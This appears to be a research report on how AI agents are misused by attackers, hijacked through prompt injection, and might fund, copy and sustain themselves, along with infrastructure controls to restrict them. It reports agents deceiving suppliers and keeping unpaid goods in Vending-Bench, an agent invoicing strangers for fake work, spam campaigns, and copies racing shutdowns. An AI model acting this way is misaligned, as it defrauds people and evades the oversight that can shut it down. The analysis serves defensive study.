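| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | A custom framework for managing agents, and public ones | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
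| Russian-speaking criminal | Public agent frameworks | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |

MCP standardises tool servers, but Anthropic doesn't say which protocol the Changsha group used. The table shows no obvious link between the type of connection and the scale of the attack. It couldn't reliably show one, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and they differ in almost every other way.

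Public frameworks such as PentAGI are better evidence that copying matters. According to Anthropic, they give anyone who downloads them much of the set-up behind the 2025 campaign, and every class of attacker it investigated now works in a similar way. But these frameworks are complete harnesses, so their spread shows that a ready-made system is useful, not that the connector inside it is.

Other companies report a similar mixture. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker using two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. It also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Google's Gemini model to decide where to tap and swipe. The malware was helped by a structured interface that phones already had, their accessibility features, which provided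 a text description of the screen to send to Gemini.

A mention of MCP in a threat report doesn't always mean that an attacker used it. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* summarises an earlier Google report in which the Chinese group APT31 used made-up scenarios involving Hexstrike's MCP tools as a cover story in its prompts to Gemini.

OpenAI's cases depend even less on connectors. The cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and influence operations, and a scammer can paste a model's text into a dating app without an agent protocol. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that the people behind these cases used ChatGPT and related API access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

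### Would a command line have been enough?

The 2025 attackers would probably have managed without MCP. Most of their tools were standard security programs, and Claude Code can run commands by itself. They would have needed to write their own code to pass requests and results between Claude and the tools, but this is routine programming. A well-resourced group with a coding agent could plausibly have done it in days or weeks.

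Later cases support this view. ITPro reports a case from Google's September 2026 threat report in which a criminal took under six hours to plan, build and run an attack that stole thousands of login credentials. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. ITPro's account mentions no protocol. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also often gave an agent a general goal and let it write whatever scripts it needed. In one of their attacks, Claude helped the attacker understand and use the victim's APIs. The attacker benefited from good documentation that the software company had written for its customers.

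Criminals have also got past sign-up checks without agent protocols. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking criminal had a system that used bots and commercial CAPTCHA-solving services to mass-produce verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. This is reason to doubt that identity checks at such firms are a strong barrier against organised crime, although it doesn't show that an agent could pass them alone.

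The best argument that standard interfaces have made misuse easier is that a capable group chose MCP when it had other options. MCP presumably saved the group some effort, and it may have made the system easier to extend or repair. It could save much more effort for people who can't write software, although coding agents that write connectors are reducing that benefit.

Some of the disagreement is about what "easier" means. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025). Anthropic likewise says that none of its 2026 cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, but it argues that AI has reduced the effort attacks take, because agents now do work that used to require a team. Both can be right, because a protocol could make known attacks easier without making any new attack possible, and easier attacks can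 still do a lot more damage in total.

### Model, harness or protocol?

The largest public dataset on this kind of misuse comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

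About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but users who worked only through the chat window, only through the API or only through coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This comparison covers how a person reaches the model, whereas MCP standardises how the model reaches other systems. Someone using Claude Code might have connected it to many MCP servers or to none, so the result is not clear evidence against the claim about interfaces.

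The dataset also shows that much misuse happens before an agent has to act on anyone's network. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the users used the model to help develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. A connector to outside tools matters much less when the attacker mainly wants code.

The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. The researchers attribute the difference to the group's harness, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because the model's contribution is one of the things the score measures. It also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the MCP servers that were part of it.

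The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. MCP was spreading over the same period, but models were also improving, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. We can't determine from this trend which change was responsible.

An experiment could separate the three contributions by changing one component at a time:

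| Component | What it did in the 2025 campaign | How to isolate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chose actions, wrote code and analysed data | Change the model and keep everything else |
| Harness | Divided up the work and kept records between sessions | Give the same model and tools a basic harness |
| Protocol | Carried requests and results between Claude and the tools | Connect the same tools by ordinary commands |

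In the closest existing experiment, by Singer and colleagues, the toolkit could have supplied the same expertise over any kind of connection, so the study tested the harness rather than a standard interface.

A good test of the protocol would measure people's time as well as the agents' success. A connector might cut preparation from a week to a day without making an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers could randomly assign people with different levels of skill to work with or without ready-made MCP servers on a simulated network, and record how long they took to get a working system and how many agents they could supervise. Letting both groups use a coding agent would show whether the standard still saves time when AI can write the connectors.

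AI developers could also use data from the accounts they ban to check whether attackers who used MCP handled more targets per person than attackers with similar skills and the same model who didn't. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect operations that use MCP servers, so it may soon have the data for this. Anthropic's published estimates of uplift compare attacks with and without AI, so they combine the effects of the model, the harness and the protocol.

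### GLM-5.2 and private access

For many attackers, access to a capable model is probably a bigger constraint than the connector. The 2025 group had to pose as a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing before Claude would comply, and Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and banned the accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids both problems and can use MCP just as easily, because it is an open standard.

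GLM-5.2 made this option much more attractive when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. It was still well behind the best closed models on CAISI's two main cyber tests, one on exploiting known browser flaws and one made up of difficult security puzzles:

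| Model | Browser flaws | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber questions, but none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to exploit a software flaw. The refusals offer little protection because users can remove them.

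Joshua Saxe takes the argument furthest in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Attackers who use a company's model leave records of their methods and targets, and Saxe thinks this risk had kept many of them from using agents seriously. Anyone with eight high-end data-centre processors can avoid it by running GLM-5.2 themselves. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, along with harnesses to run them.

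Attackers' behaviour in 2026 fits this only partly. Anthropic describes a busy criminal trade in stolen Claude access. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which provided free computing power and made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. If private open-weight models already met attackers' needs, we would expect less effort to steal access to closed ones. However, many of these operations may have started before GLM-5.2 came out, and Anthropic can't see attackers who have stopped using Claude.

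The trade in stolen model access also suggests that capable models are scarcer than connectors such as MCP servers, which attackers can download for free instead of stealing. Connectors may still be essential to an attack, but removing a user's model access would probably disrupt it more than removing MCP, which the attacker could replace.

How much the choice of model matters also depends on the task. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models used a search tool to estimate where anonymous social media users lived. GLM-5.2's median error was 31.0 km, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5's 31.3 km, and the best model's was 20.1 km. On a simulated drone-guidance task, models' success rates ranged from 5% to 80%. For tasks like locating users, attackers could switch to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and lose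 little accuracy.

### Hijacking honest agents

Protocols can also cause harm when the agent's user has done nothing wrong. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads from tools, websites or messages. If the agent follows them, it may leak data or misuse its access. A protocol that connects agents to more outside services gives attackers more places to hide these instructions.

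Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, looked for weaknesses caused by MCP's own design. They counted 275 rules in a 2025 version of the standard, and only 59 (21.5%) applied to everyone unconditionally. The rest were optional or applied only in certain circumstances, so that very different agents could use the same standard. For example, a server that changes its tools should notify the agent's software, but the official Python software kit omitted this notice. A malicious server could therefore rewrite a tool's description, and the model would read the new text without the user knowing it had changed.

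Yang and colleagues' automated analysis found 1,270 missing rules across MCP's ten official software kits and classed 1,265 of them as potential security risks. That total probably overstates the danger, because about 14% of the missing rules were false alarms and a test that classes nearly every omission as a risk doesn't separate serious problems from trivial ones. The response from the kits' maintainers is more informative. The researchers sent them a random sample of 26 problems, and they acknowledged 20 and gave 5 high priority.

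Criminals have already hijacked agents in real attacks. Anthropic reports that the Russian-speaking criminal placed malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then sent back its API keys for several AI providers. Anthropic's account doesn't mention MCP, and hijacking doesn't require it. CAISI tested hijacking by putting malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the closed US models.

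Under a shared standard, any flaw in a popular kit affects every agent built with it, but a single fix can protect them all if developers install it. With separate connectors, each flaw would affect fewer agents, but many flaws would probably never get fixed.

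## Could an agent pay for its own operation?

Agents can hold money and spend it on computing power, but they don't yet seem able to earn enough to keep themselves running. In two real-money tests in late 2026, agents ran a total of 22 businesses, and none made a profit. Standard interfaces have helped agents with spending much more than with earning.

A criminal who runs an agent can pay its bills, but an agent with nobody in charge has to pay them itself or find someone who will. Self-funding is a good test of whether cleaner interfaces make dangerous capabilities emerge earlier, because payment protocols remove some of the agent's obstacles but not others.

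### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected income over some period at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected income. The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

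The formula leaves out account closures. When a company closes one of an agent's accounts, the agent may lose the balance and the customers, and may have to set up a replacement. We can account for this by adding the daily chance of a closure multiplied by its cost.

If computing costs $2 an hour and the agent loses an account every ten days at a cost of $200, it has to earn $68 a day to break even, with $48 going to computing and an average of $20 to lost accounts. These numbers are illustrative, but the computing cost is realistic. Qu and colleagues cite a model from the Chinese company MiniMax that can run for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, while the agents in one of the 2026 tests cost about $133 a day each.

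A standard interface affects some of these terms much more than others:

| Term | In the example | What a standard interface could change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $48 a day | Fewer model calls per task, at the same price per call |
| Cost of a closure | $200 | Less work to set up a replacement, but lost customers stay lost |
| Frequency of closures | Every ten days | Could rise or fall, since firms can recognise agents more easily |
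| Transaction fees | Ignored | Much lower for very small payments |
| Income | $68 a day needed | Easier to take payment, but no easier to find buyers |

If a protocol cut the computing cost by a quarter and halved the cost of a closure, the agent would need $46 a day instead of $68. That would make an agent earning $60 a day profitable, but an agent earning nothing would still run out of money, only a little later. A protocol can therefore make self-funding possible sooner only for agents that already earn nearly enough.

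An agent can also go broke even if it earns enough on average. Suppose it starts with $100 and earns $75 a day. After three days without a closure, it would have $181 after paying its operating costs, which is still less than the $200 cost of a closure. If the chance of a closure is 10% a day, the agent has a 27% chance of going broke within the first three days (1 − 0.9^3).

### Holding and spending money

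Banks open accounts for people and companies, and an agent is neither. But whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group spanning several universities, reviewed what this might lead to in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, June 2026). The review uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, which might also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself.

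The review treats such agents as an emerging risk but states that a wallet does not make an agent independent. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever runs the agent's server can still switch it off. An agent can also pay automatically without cryptocurrency, since programs can use ordinary financial systems.

Other people can also block an agent's payments. Most agent payments in cryptocurrency use stablecoins. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest, can freeze them and do so when sanctions require it. Cryptocurrencies with no issuer tend to have volatile prices, which makes it harder to budget for a fixed bill.

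Financial regulators have mostly applied their rules where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom regulators would enforce those rules against if no person directs an agent's transactions.

Blockchains also have a structured interface, but one that leaves little room for error. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares them with ordinary web APIs. A mistaken request to a weather service returns wrong information, whereas a mistaken payment on a blockchain is final. A company can limit what an API key allows, but anyone who obtains a wallet's key can take everything in it. An agent may therefore be able to make payments easily but still be bad at keeping its money.

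An agent can also put money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds a balance and pays it out under fixed rules. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes these programs as immutable, so shutting down an agent might not stop payments it has already arranged.

Qu and colleagues report that some model providers and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, and there are decentralised markets where people rent out their own processors. If a seller asks only for payment, an agent with money can buy computing power as easily as a person can, but it may get poor value. Allen and colleagues warn that even when the price per processor-hour is low, slow connections between machines can make the whole job more expensive. They think these markets best suit running existing models on work that isn't urgent. Much of what a self-funding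 agent might do is work of this kind, but nobody has systematically compared the costs with those of ordinary cloud services.

### A simulated vending machine

The best-known test of whether agents can run a business is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version adds difficulties from real deployments, such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent.

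In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each agent started with $500. Subtracting that amount from the final balance and dividing by 365 gives a daily profit:

| Model | Average final balance | Profit per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |

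All five models made money consistently enough to multiply their starting balance at least 18 times, but the best daily profit wouldn't cover $48 of computing. This comparison is loose, because the simulation's designers decide how much customers buy, and a real agent could run more than one machine. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always earn more.

Some of the profit came from conduct that would cause trouble in a real business. All three models in the September test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

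Income and account closures are therefore linked. Suppose dishonesty raises an agent's income from $60 to $90 a day, but companies close its accounts every three days instead of every ten. At $200 each, closures would cost about $67 a day, and the agent's daily loss would grow from $8 to about $25.

### Real businesses

Agents have done much worse with real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. They had used about $2,800 of model time and spent another $360 on real-world transactions, or about $150 per agent per day in total.

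One agent, built on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to Stripe invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so it's unknown whether anyone would have paid. Another agent, built on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly.

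The invoices are a clear case of a clean interface making misuse easier, though the interface didn't make the agent self-funding. Stripe had made it simple to bill customers, and when the agent couldn't find any, it used the same tool to bill strangers.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models in December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. The agents received US bank accounts, debit cards, Stripe payments, web hosting, browsers and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

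All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing but spent only $65 per business on advertising. Businesses that found customers often lost more. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and one called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177.

This is strong evidence that attracting enough customers is the main obstacle at present. Andon Labs had supplied nearly everything that account and payment protocols offer, and the agents still couldn't cover their spending. Better protocols would have made little difference to these businesses.

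The test doesn't show that agents can't run a profitable business. Many businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, and advertising may take longer than that to pay off. The rules also excluded dishonest methods that an unsupervised agent might use.

Longer trials have had mixed results. Anthropic's office shop eventually had few loss-making weeks, but many of its customers worked for Anthropic, which made the agent. An AI-run shop in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money quickly when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

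Freelance work may be a more promising source of income. Qu and colleagues argued that agents were still poor at it, based on 2025 results from the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3% on that benchmark. If clients paid $50 for each acceptable project and nothing for the rest, an agent with that success rate would need to attempt about 3.3 projects a day to earn $68. That seems feasible if someone supplies the projects, as the benchmark does. A real freelancer also has to find clients and keep a good reputation, which would be difficult for an agent that fails on more than half of its projects.

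No one seems to have published audited accounts for an agent that paid all its own costs from sales. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is around $29 a day, less than half what the agent in the example needs, and the income depended on a platform that could stop paying.

### Speculation and gifts

The largest sums linked to agents have come from people betting on them. Since late 2024, many projects have sold cryptocurrency tokens connected to an agent that supposedly invests money. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied the finances of 11 of these agents and their 925,323 token holders in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. The agents' treasuries still had more than $30 million in gains they hadn't cashed out. The token holders had lost a total of $191.7 million, an average of about $207 each.

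These gains are poor evidence that the agents could pay for their own operation. In a separate sample of ten projects, only three actively traded with pooled money. Even where the transactions were public, the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent or a person had started them. The team behind ElizaOS, a popular framework for such agents, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, which if anything would bias them in the industry's favor.

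Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is a well-known example. Its money came from a memecoin, a token whose price depends mostly on online enthusiasm, and from a private investment by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, rather than from useful work.

However, an agent can pay its bills with money from any source. A gift of $25,000 would cover costs of $68 a day for about a year. An agent that attracts attention could therefore keep running for a long time before it could earn enough to cover its costs, but this is hard to repeat. Yu and colleagues found that the agents' tokens had fallen by 93% on average from their highest prices, and a thousand copies of a famous chatbot wouldn't each attract a rich supporter.

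### Copying an agent without copying its model

An agent that rents a model through an API doesn't need the model's weights to copy itself. The copy needs the agent's prompts and memory, a harness, a server and access to the same model or a similar one. AISI's 2025 replication tests allowed for agents of this kind.

This makes copying much easier. The text files that distinguish one agent from another in OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. At 10 megabits a second, the text files would take a fraction of a second to send and the weights more than nine days. Copying weights is one of the steps that agents found hardest in 2025, and an agent of this kind can skip it.

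An agent that calls a model through an API depends on the model's provider, which can see its requests and close its account. But the provider has to notice the agent first, and a server making such calls looks much like many ordinary web applications. An agent that loses access could switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model on rented processors, where no model provider can cut it off.

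Running its own model could cost an agent much more. At $2 per processor-hour, one data-centre processor costs $48 a day, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself across three continents. GLM-5.2 needs eight processors, at $384 a day. Allen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, another large open-weight model, can run on 16, which would cost $768 a day. Several agents could share a server and split the bill, but they would all stop if someone shut it down.

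An agent thus has to choose between a cheap model that a company can withdraw and a more independent one it may not be able to afford. Cheaper and better small models would weaken this constraint more than any payment protocol.

### Copies against shutdowns

Having several copies protects an agent against losing any one server. Qu and colleagues express the condition for survival as a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

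The group of copies survives if it creates working copies faster than people shut them down. Replacing lost copies also raises the income the agents need. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance per day of permanent shutdown, and starting a new one costs $100. To keep their numbers steady, the agents each have to save $10 a day for replacements, so each needs $78 a day instead of $68.

The calculation assumes that shutdowns are independent. But if copies rent the same model from the same company, a company that learns to recognise one of them could close all their accounts on the same day. Copies that share a wallet could also lose all their money at once, because whoever controls the wallet can withdraw it.

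Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with shared wallets, or with arrangements that send part of each copy's surplus to the developer, because both let the developer profit. If so, many early "self-funding" agents will have an owner the authorities can look for. The owner's share would also leave the agents less income to spend on new copies.

Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent could be profitable at just one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. This is reasonable, because waiting costs little. One of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs test slept for more than 40 hours in a row. If an idle server cost 50 cents a day, $300 would keep it running for 600 days. But an agent that is nearly always asleep can't do much harm, so surviving this way is much less worrying than earning enough to spread.

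They also argue that action by governments and cloud companies would make these agents rarer without preventing them entirely, and that even a few could matter, as early botnets did. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have taken over. Botnets show that software can be hard to remove, but they are weak evidence about self-funding because their operators don't pay for the computers.

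### Taking money and computing power

Stealing computing power also lowers the income an agent needs to break even. If the agent in the example ran entirely on stolen processors, as agents have done in tests, it would not need the $48 a day for computing.

More money and computing power help with almost any goal, which Allen and colleagues cite as a reason that an agent deployed for a harmless purpose might seek them without being told to. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that training adds to the problem by rewarding agents for being very aggressive about completing tasks.

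The businesses provide some evidence of this. Nobody told the Qwen agent to bill strangers for imaginary work, or GPT-6 Sol to keep goods it hadn't paid for, but people had told both agents to make money. These cases show agents choosing dishonest ways to reach an assigned goal, not an agent with an unrelated task deciding to acquire resources for itself.

Claude Mythos 5's failed attempt to buy a phone number is closer to an agent paying for its own operation. But the model was still pursuing its task, and a phone number would not have given it nearly enough money or computing power to run independently.

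Models also differ in which actions they refuse to take. In the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which limited what it could do even with a bank account and a debit card. Its failure to make sales may therefore be partly due to caution rather than inability. A less cautious model with the same skills might earn more, but it would probably also lose its accounts more often.

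## Can the same standards be used to restrict agents?

Standard interfaces can restrict agents as well as help them. A service that receives every request in a known format can more easily identify the agent, limit what it may do, record its actions and cut it off. These controls work best when the agent's user has an account to lose. They do little against an agent that runs an open-weight model on stolen computers, and few are compulsory yet.

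### Accidental obstacles and deliberate checks

Some obstacles stop agents by accident. Nobody designs a confusing sign-up form to keep agents out, so when models learn to use it, no one restores the barrier. Companies keep other obstacles, such as a bank's identity check, on purpose and can change them when somebody finds a way through.

A deliberate check can still stop working as models improve if it tests a skill. CAPTCHAs, for example, work only while models are bad at solving them. A spending limit doesn't depend on the agent lacking a skill, so a more capable agent with a $100 limit can still spend only $100.

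| Obstacle | Kept on purpose? | What it depends on | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing sign-up page | No | Agents being bad at websites | Disappears |
| CAPTCHA | Yes | Agents being bad at puzzles | Weakens unless the firm keeps changing it |
| Identity check | Yes | The applicant having a real legal identity | Weakens if agents can forge convincing documents |
| Spending limit | Yes | The payment firm enforcing it | Little, unless the agent can open more accounts |

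Agent protocols can remove accidental obstacles to agents before better models overcome them. A cloud company may have had few automated customers because its website was hard for software to use, and may not realise this until it adopts a protocol. If it still wants to keep some agents out after that, it needs a deliberate check.

### From identity to shut-off

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for controls of this kind. It defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. It compares training a model to behave well with teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras.

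Suppose a small company wants an agent to rent servers for one project. A cloud provider could restrict the agent in five steps:

1. **Identity.** The provider checks who the customer is and links the agent to that customer.
2. **Permission.** The customer gives the agent a credential that covers two servers of a certain size, for this project only, up to a total of $200.
3. **Rate limit.** The provider accepts only a few requests a minute from the agent.
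4. **Log.** The provider records each request with an identifier for that particular running copy of the agent.
5. **Revocation.** If something goes wrong, the provider cancels the credential and rejects the agent's next request.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the customer's name private and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. An identifier could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators trace a harmful task that the agent had split into harmless-looking parts.

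Limits on amount and rate matter most when nobody notices a problem straight away. An agent that mistakenly made a $50 payment every second would lose $180,000 in an hour. A limit of ten payments an hour would reduce that loss to $500, and a total limit of $200 would cap the loss at $200 however long the fault lasted.

Revoking the credential stops new requests, but a server that the agent has already rented keeps running until the provider shuts it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent infrastructure as less mature at detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which is what the last two steps do.

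Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents. If a worm spread through AI agents, a service could close the agents' channel and leave the one for people open. This would contain the worm only if most of the infected agents were using the agents' channel.

Another proposal is certification, in which an auditor vouches for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. But certificates may not be reliable. Chan and colleagues cite research that found that websites with one company's privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A certificate can also go out of date. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server.

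### Keeping limits outside the model

A user can tell an agent never to spend more than $200, but the agent may disobey if someone tricks it or if it loses the instruction when its context fills up. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes the latter problem. A payment firm can reject any payment that would take the total over $200 without relying on the agent's memory or judgement.

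*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) applies this idea to the whole harness. An operating system treats the programs people run on it as untrusted. Programs need permission from its core, the kernel, to open a file or use the network, and the kernel enforces its rules even if a program is malicious. The paper argues that a harness should treat its model the same way.

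Narrow interfaces can make agents easier to restrict. An agent with an unrestricted command line can do nearly anything its user can, so a harness can't easily separate allowed actions from forbidden ones. A tool that only fetches weather forecasts can't read the user's emails, and a harness can easily check each request to it. But an agent with a narrow interface fails when the action it needs is missing, as command-line agents often did on desktop tasks.

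The researchers tested four popular open-source agents against 16 kinds of attack, in which a stranger or a malicious add-on tried to misuse the agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Security first, with fewer features | 7 of 12 that applied |
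| Nanobot | Very small program | 7 of 15 that applied |

Restrictions helped only where they covered every route. All four agents could be induced to message people they had no reason to contact, and only NemoClaw stopped its agent from fetching arbitrary web addresses. An attacker could tamper with the agent's log on three of the four. A service should therefore keep its own record rather than depend on the agent's.

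The choice of model mattered more on OpenClaw, the agent with the fewest protections, than on IronClaw. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. Switching to GPT-5.5 reduced successful attacks on OpenClaw from 16 to 5, but on IronClaw only from 7 to 6. The figure of 5 may be too low, because the researchers mostly didn't adapt the attacks to the new model.

These protections are meant for honest users whose agents someone else is trying to misuse. A criminal who runs an agent also controls its harness and can remove any limits in it. Restricting that agent requires limits somewhere the criminal doesn't control, such as at a bank, a cloud provider or a website.

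### What early choices make hard to change

Security features are much harder to add once a standard is popular. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. It became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. A system for authenticating the internet's directory of names dates from 2005, but its adoption is still below 10%.

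MCP has already had similar trouble. Its March 2025 version made authorisation optional and relied on a registration method that many developers found hard to implement. A study of servers that used authorisation found that 96.6% of them had a flaw in how they handled registration. The November 2025 version switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

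Identity requirements could have the same problem. If only 5% of agents carry a verifiable identity, a shop that demands one turns away 95% of its automated customers. That share falls to 5% once 95% of agents carry one, so every shop has a reason to wait for other shops to demand it first, unless the protocol requires identity from the start or somebody forces the change.

Bucknall and colleagues credit the adoption of HTTPS to free certificates, browser warnings about insecure sites, and a US government requirement for federal websites. They suggest equivalents for agents, such as free automated scanning of MCP servers and a default warning when an agent connects to an unverified one.

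The comparison is imperfect because websites and their visitors both benefited from encryption, whereas a person with harmful aims gains nothing from carrying an identity. Bucknall and colleagues also don't try to show that MCP is already too widespread to fix.

A small group decides which restrictions go into MCP. MCP's two lead maintainers have lifetime appointments and the final say, and eight companies choose all but one of the leaders of the foundation that looks after it. So few people can impose a security requirement quickly, but they could also reject one that would hurt their employers. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power.

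### Using the screen instead

An agent blocked by a restricted API can try the website instead, and good models now succeed about as often through a screen as through an API with the same actions. Pirch and colleagues point out that agents increasingly connect to tools directly, without MCP, so even a perfectly controlled MCP server may handle only part of what an agent does.

Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would prefer their own channel if it was simpler, faster and less limited than the website. They said this might be urgent, because agents were bad at using websites in early 2025 but might soon improve. Agents have since improved a lot, so the channel's main remaining attractions are speed and cost.

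A website can increase the difference in speed between its screen interface and its API. Suppose it allows each account 60 actions an hour through the screen, and 6,000 through an API for agents that identify themselves. An anonymous agent with one account would need 100 hours to do an hour's worth of API work. With 100 accounts it could keep up, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the website prevents one agent from opening many accounts.

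Services can avoid much of this problem by attaching limits to the account. DigitalOcean's control panel and API create the same servers in the same customer's account, so a limit of two servers could apply to both, and an agent couldn't get around it by switching from the API to the control panel. Account limits work for rentals, purchases and money transfers, but not for pages that anyone can read without signing in.

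### Moving somewhere less careful

Restrictions may also push harmful agents towards services that don't check their customers, or towards other people's badly protected machines. Such machines seem to be common. ClawBeat's *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) summarises tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found basic unpatched flaws at various smaller AI cloud providers. Smart home devices are another possible target.

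This displacement could make a restriction counterproductive. Imagine that 100 people try to commit fraud with agents on cloud services that detect half of them, so 50 succeed. A new identity rule makes 40 of them give up, and the other 60 move to services that detect only one in ten, so 54 succeed. If the rule had made 50 people give up, 45 would have succeeded. Nobody seems to have measured how many people such rules deter from misusing agents, or how much detection falls when the rest move, so we can't yet say how often restrictions would backfire.

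Moving has costs, though. The self-funding agent in the earlier example needed $68 a day to break even when computing cost $2 an hour. If an unchecked provider charged $3, the agent would need $92. That would stop some agents that were barely profitable, but it might not deter a criminal with other income.
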